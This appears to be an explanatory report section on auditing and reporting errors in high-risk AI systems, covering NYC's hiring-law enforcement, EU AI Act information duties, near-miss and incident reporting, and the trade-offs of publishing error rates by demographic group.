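New York City has done little to find out who is breaking Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had found one. The figure of 17 refers to possible breaches, not companies, and none has been proved. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit also criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed bias audits. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

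### What developers and operators must tell each other

Under EU rules that start in 2027 and 2028, the developer of a high-risk system must give operators (the organisations that use it) instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how the system performs for particular groups. If another company rebrands the system or turns it into a high-risk product, the original developer must also tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

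A developer should also explain what the system predicts and where the ground truth came from. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted costs instead of medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. An error rate calculated against recorded costs could have missed this disparity. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

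The operator must monitor the system and tell the developer about serious incidents immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The developer must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation of an incident. Overwriting the training data or log files could count as such a change, so a developer should save the old version before installing a fix.

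The exchange of information is weakest for ordinary errors. The Act's monitoring rule refers to data that operators "may" provide, so a developer can't count on receiving it. In Barcelona, the maker of the search platform didn't give the employment agency its matching rules or the results of any fairness tests, and employers didn't systematically tell the agency whom they had hired. With this information missing, neither the agency nor the platform's maker could have worked out how often the platform overlooked good candidates.

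Privacy law also limits what operators can send developers. Since July 2026, the European Union has allowed operators of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Operators can count the errors in each group and send developers only the totals, but developers can't use these to recheck individual cases. The law doesn't require operators to check for bias in this way.

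A contract can fill many of these gaps. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing. A contract could also require the operator to send a monthly return with these figures for each group:

- the number of cases the system handled, and the number it flagged
- the number of flagged and unflagged cases that someone checked, and how they chose them
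- the number of errors of each type, including those that staff caught in time
- the system version and threshold in use.

With these figures, the developer could calculate error rates and combine results from several sites. If 20 hospitals each have six patients with abnormal hips, no single hospital can precisely measure the fracture detector's error rate on these patients, but together the hospitals have 120 cases.

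### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, often because somebody caught it. Suppose a fracture detector misses 40 fractures a year at each of two hospitals. At the first, a radiologist reads every x-ray within an hour and catches 38 of them. The second has no radiologist at night, and its staff catch only 25. If the first hospital reports only the two misses that harmed a patient, the second has no warning that it should expect 15 uncaught misses a year.

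The AI Act doesn't require developers to report incidents that aren't serious. An operator that has reason to think a system is dangerous must tell the developer and the authorities, but it must also stop using the system, which may make staff reluctant to report a danger. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists near misses among the information developers should include in a report, but only if the near misses appear connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

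Medical device law handles near misses better. In the EU, manufacturers must report incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health, even if they didn't. The US rule on malfunctions has a similar effect for manufacturers. But US hospitals, which see the near misses, don't have to report malfunctions.

### Incident databases and flaw reports

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. Its *Incident 1305* is a single entry, with four news reports, on the bias in UK police face search software, which police use about 25,000 times a month. The entry is dated 5 December 2025, the day after the Home Office published the test results, not the day of any wrong match. The editors group similar cases under an existing entry as "variants" instead of counting them as new incidents.

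The number of entries therefore depends on what journalists cover and how editors group cases. It can't be converted into an error rate because nobody records how many times people used each system without trouble. The OECD's incidents monitor collects cases automatically from the news, so its count can rise just because newspapers are more interested in AI. These databases are more useful to auditors for finding possible failure modes to test for.

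Coordinated flaw reporting comes from software security. An outside researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows an agreed time to fix it, and then publishes the details. This can prevent harm that an incident database would record only after it happened. If many products use the same model, the developer may need to warn other companies. Researchers also need a promise that the developer won't sue them or close their accounts for testing in good faith.

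The number of flaw reports isn't an error rate either, because researchers look for failures on purpose and popular systems attract more of them.

### Telling the people affected

From December 2027, EU rules require operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. New York employers must notify candidates at least 10 business days before using a hiring tool.

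These notices either come before an error is found or are given only if the person asks. None of the three sets of rules normally requires an organisation to contact people when an audit later finds that the system was wrong about them. Institutions can be slow to tell even each other about errors. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias in police face search more than a year after police chiefs did.

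An organisation can often use its own records to find the people affected by an error. Suppose a welfare office discovers that its system wrongly counts back pay as undeclared income. The office can search for every flagged claim that included back pay and recheck those decisions. It can then write to the people it wrongly penalised, explaining the mistake and how to challenge anything that is still wrong.

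### Whether to publish group results

Publishing error counts by group lets other organisations forecast what a system would do to their own population. It also lets outsiders check an audit's claims. For example, *Applied and Filtered* reports that the non-EU group had 242 members and that 0.077% of them reached an employer. One person out of 242 would be about 0.4%, so the two figures can't describe the same group. Readers can notice this only because the audit gives a count as well as a percentage.

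Small numbers are still a reasonable objection to publishing. In the Barcelona data, staff shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5% of 285 pairings with a vacancy, compared with 11.9% for men. If the pairings were independent, the true rate would be between about 2% and 6%, well below the men's. But a few people may account for many of the pairings, which would make that range too narrow. The audit also reports that no non-binary candidate reached an employer. Even if they reached employers at the same rate as Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, there would be almost a one in four chance of seeing none. The agency should publish such results with the number of people and an uncertainty interval, and combine several years where it can.

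New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools handle small groups less well. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate. In a pool of a million applicants, that could exclude a group of almost 20,000 people, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. The cutoff should be based on the number of people in a category rather than its share of the data.

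Small groups also raise privacy concerns, because a table showing one wrongly flagged person in a village may identify them. Even if the publisher hides that number, readers can sometimes work it out from the others. If there were 40 wrong flags in total and 39 in the other groups, the hidden figure is one. The publisher can merge small groups or hide a second figure, and give the full table to a regulator.

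Companies also fear that a published gap will be used against them in court. This strongly discourages voluntary publication, since a company that tests carefully takes on more legal risk than one that never tests. Requiring every company to publish would remove much of that disadvantage. Lawmakers could also reduce the penalties for companies that find a gap, disclose it and fix it promptly, while keeping the right to compensation for people who were harmed.

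A company may improve the published figure without improving the system. If a hiring tool recommends 50% of one group and 35% of another, its impact ratio is 0.7. The company could raise the ratio to 0.8 by recommending another 5% of the second group at random, but the tool would be no better at recognising good candidates. Publishing how often the tool wrongly recommends and wrongly rejects people in each group would make this easier to detect, if the employer knows whether some of the people the tool rejected were good candidates. Auditors should also choose the test cases themselves and keep them secret until the test is over, so that a developer can't tune the system to them.
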